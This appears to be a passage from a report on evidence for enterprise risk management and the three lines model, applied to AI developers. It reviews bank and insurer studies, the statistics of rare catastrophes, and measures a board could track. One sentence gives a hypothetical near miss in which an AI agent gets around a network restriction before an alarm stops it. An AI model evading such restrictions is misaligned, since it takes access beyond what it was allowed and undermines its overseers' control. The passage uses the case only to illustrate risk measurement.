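Insurers with ERM are worth almost 12% more than those without it, but this gap could exist even if ERM did nothing, because well-managed insurers may be more likely to adopt it. Hoyt and Liebenberg tried to correct for this by jointly estimating which insurers choose ERM and how it affects their value. The correction depends on assumptions about qualities that the data don't record, such as good management, and nobody can check those assumptions directly.

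A yes-or-no measure of ERM also distorts results. According to *The Value of Investing in Enterprise Risk Management*, several studies used the appointment of a chief risk officer as a sign that a company had adopted ERM. But a company can appoint one without changing how it manages risk, or give the title to somebody who already does the job. These misclassifications usually hide part of any real effect, whereas the effect is exaggerated because well-run companies are more likely to adopt ERM. The two errors could partly cancel out, but nobody knows which is larger.

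McShane, Nair and Rustambekov, in *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?*, used Standard & Poor's ratings of insurers' risk management. Insurers that were better at traditional risk management, which handles each type of risk separately, were worth more, but a higher rating for ERM brought no further increase. This result does not fit the expectation among ERM's supporters that coordination itself adds value. European insurers with a high-quality rating, however, had a Tobin's Q about 6.5% higher.

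The largest estimate comes from *The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity*, which used maturity scores from 2006 to 2011 on a five-point scale. Companies with mature ERM had a Q about 25% higher. Risk executives scored their own companies, though, and may have rated them too highly. Top executives' involvement in ERM was the part of the score most closely tied to value, which could mean that investors pay more for companies with attentive executives.

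All these studies measure success by increases in company value. By that standard, buying the safeguard in the first section's example would be a mistake, because most of its benefit went to people outside the company.

### Risk officers and losses at American banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, came closer to measuring danger. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From company filings they built a yearly index of how strong each bank's risk function was, using six facts:

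- whether the bank had a CRO;
- whether the CRO was an executive officer;
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives;
- the CRO's pay, without shares and options, relative to the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

The outcome measured was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical difference between banks) had 5.4% to 13.2% less tail risk the following year, depending on the method. That is equivalent to an average loss on those days of 4.1% to 4.4%, compared with 4.7% for the average bank. Banks with a high index before the 2007–08 crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

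The effect is modest enough to be believable, but a cautious culture may lead a bank both to take fewer risks and to hire stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also compared each bank with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences in culture. A bank's attitude could still change, for example after a bad year, and lead it both to cut its risks and to strengthen its risk office.

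To test whether changing attitudes explained the result, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. This predicted how strong a bank's own risk function would be later, and they argued that it should not affect the bank's later losses in any other way. The result held, but the argument fails if banks of similar size also changed their lending or trading in similar ways. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes can't explain the whole result, and they believe that attitudes and risk functions both matter in practice.

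One of their findings supports the sceptics, because a bank's attitude to risk seems to persist even after heavy losses. The banks with the worst losses in 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade, and did not strengthen them any faster.

The index also contains some guesswork about pay, because American companies have to publish the pay of only their five highest-paid executives. The CRO was one of them in 20.5% of the yearly observations. For most of the rest, the researchers assumed a figure slightly below the fifth-highest salary. They argue that this makes an effect harder to find, which is probably right if most of the missing CROs earned much less than that.

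Ellul and Yerramilli's study leaves unclear which features of the safer banks a board should copy. When they separated the CRO's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight and compared each bank with itself over time, neither had a statistically significant link to tail risk. During the crisis, lower tail risk was associated mainly with better board oversight, and higher profits mainly with a better-paid CRO. Having a CRO can't explain the differences between banks in 2008, because by then every bank in the sample had one.

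*The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul, 2015) reviews the later evidence and concludes that a strong, independent risk function can restrain tail risk if it suits the bank's business model and culture. This conclusion is sensible, but Ellul also co-wrote the main study.

### Does the reporting line matter?

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared the characteristics of 372 American banks in 2006 with how their shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with a CRO among their top executives did no better than the others.

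Aebi and colleagues also had data on reporting lines for 85 of the banks, most of them larger ones. Where the CRO reported directly to the board, the bank's shares did about 24 percentage points better than those of other banks, after allowing for differences such as size and capital. Where the CRO reported to the chief executive, they did about 28 points worse. These differences are very large, given that shares in this group fell 26% on average.

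These results come from very few banks, however. Only seven CROs reported to the board and six to the chief executive. If luck had raised one of the seven banks' returns by 70 points, the average for all seven would have risen by 10. The results held in several checks, including one that used profits instead of share returns. But a bank that chose such a rare reporting line in 2006 was probably unusual in other ways, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to correct for this. Among insurers, *The Value of Investing in Enterprise Risk Management* links better results to risk managers who report to either the board or the chief executive.

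The findings on risk committees suggest that a company shouldn't be judged on whether it has one without considering how active it is. In one estimate, having a committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each annual meeting was associated with returns about 5 points higher. Taken literally, this means a committee had to meet seven times a year to be better than none, and the average one met about four times. The sample included only about 20 committees, so the exact threshold is unreliable, but it is plausible that an inactive committee is useless.

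Banks with more independent directors, or more directors with a background in finance, did no better and in some estimates did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that, before the crisis, boards had pushed managers to take risks that shareholders wanted. An AI developer could have the same problem if its independent directors represent investors who want faster growth.

### The missing test of the three lines

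None of these studies tests the three lines model as a whole. In 2022, Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk to an acceptable level, keeps executives and directors informed about the main risks, or helps a company obey the rules on risk. His later paper on internal audit lists many studies of that function, which is only one of the three lines.

A 2022 study by Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi of the 500 largest companies in Denmark found that companies that followed first- and second-line practices more closely had better financial results. The study did not cover internal audit, the third line, and profitable companies may simply have more money to spend on risk staff.

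Schuett suggests three reasons for the gap. Researchers can't randomly assign companies to adopt the model, companies apply it too differently to compare easily, and practitioners may care more about profits than about risk. He therefore thinks AI developers should ask how to implement the model effectively rather than whether it works. That question is more practical, but they would still need some measure of success to answer it.

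### Why nobody can count prevented catastrophes

The obvious measure would be the number of catastrophes. Suppose ten developers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing one in any year. Over ten years, the expected number is 10 × 10 × 0.001, or 0.1. If better risk management halves each developer's chance, the expected number falls to 0.05.

| | Without better risk management | With better risk management |
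|---|---|---|
| Expected catastrophes in ten years | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance of none | 90.5% | 95.1% |

A decade without a catastrophe is the most likely result whether or not the reform reduces risk. A single catastrophe wouldn't show that the reform had failed, since one could happen even if the reform had halved the risk.

More data would help, but collecting enough would take far too long. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. To meet that standard here, they would need about 47,000 years of combined experience from developers with better risk management and the same amount from developers without it. Ten developers would take more than 9,000 years to accumulate that much experience.

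Effects on more common events can be detected with far less data. If each developer had ten serious near misses a year and better risk management halved them, comparing five developers with it to five without could reveal the difference in about a year. But well-run companies may be more likely to choose better risk management, so the difference might not be due to the risk management itself.

### What developers could measure instead

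Four measures seem practical for an AI developer, but managers who know the board tracks a measure can improve the result without reducing the risk.

| Measure | How managers could game it | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Define them narrowly or discourage reports | Auditors stage harmless incidents and count how many staff notice |
| Time to fix audit findings | Close findings on paper, or fix the easy ones first | Auditors confirm each repair, and the board sees the oldest serious finding |
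| Decisions changed after a challenge | Propose something reckless so that reviewers can tone it down | Outsiders read a sample of decisions and judge whether the changes mattered |
| Forecasts compared with results | Forecast only what is easy to predict | Auditors choose the questions |

In a near miss, an AI agent might get around a network restriction but trigger an alarm before it reaches another company's computers. The number of reported near misses is misleading because it also depends on the share that staff notice. Suppose a developer has 40 near misses in one year and notices a quarter of them, then has 20 the next year and notices three-quarters. Its reports rise from 10 to 15 although the true number has halved. If auditors also staged 20 harmless incidents in the second year and staff caught 15 of them, the board could estimate that the 15 real reports represented about 20 near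 misses.

To avoid BP's mistake with injury rates, a developer should count only near misses that could have become a catastrophe if one or two more safeguards had failed.

Repair times can mislead a board that sees only the average. If a developer fixes nine minor findings in five days each and leaves a serious one open for 300 days, the median is still five days. A list of old, unresolved problems would have made Credit Suisse's long delay over Archegos hard to miss.

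The number of decisions that change after a challenge is harder to interpret. It can be low even when the risk team is doing its job, either because the proposals were good or because researchers settled their differences with the team before submitting them. The board would have to read some of the cases to understand the number.

Forecasts are harder to explain away, because the risk team makes them before it knows the result. For example, it might estimate the chance that outside testers will get past a new model's filter within 30 days. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the testers succeed, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, while a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. After several dozen forecasts, the board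 would have a fair idea of how well the team understands the company's safeguards. But a team that is good at predicting common events may still be badly wrong about a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe.

A developer could run a small experiment that randomly assigns test reports to different kinds of review, although it couldn't randomly assign whole companies to the three lines model. Suppose auditors plant one serious error in each of 110 old test reports. The risk team reviews all of them, and an independent reviewer also checks a randomly chosen half. If one review catches 50% of the errors and two catch 75%, 110 reports would be just about enough to detect the difference reliably. Reviewers who knew about the experiment might read more carefully than usual, so the auditors would have to mix the altered reports in with ordinary work. They would also have to correct the errors before anyone relied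 on the reports.
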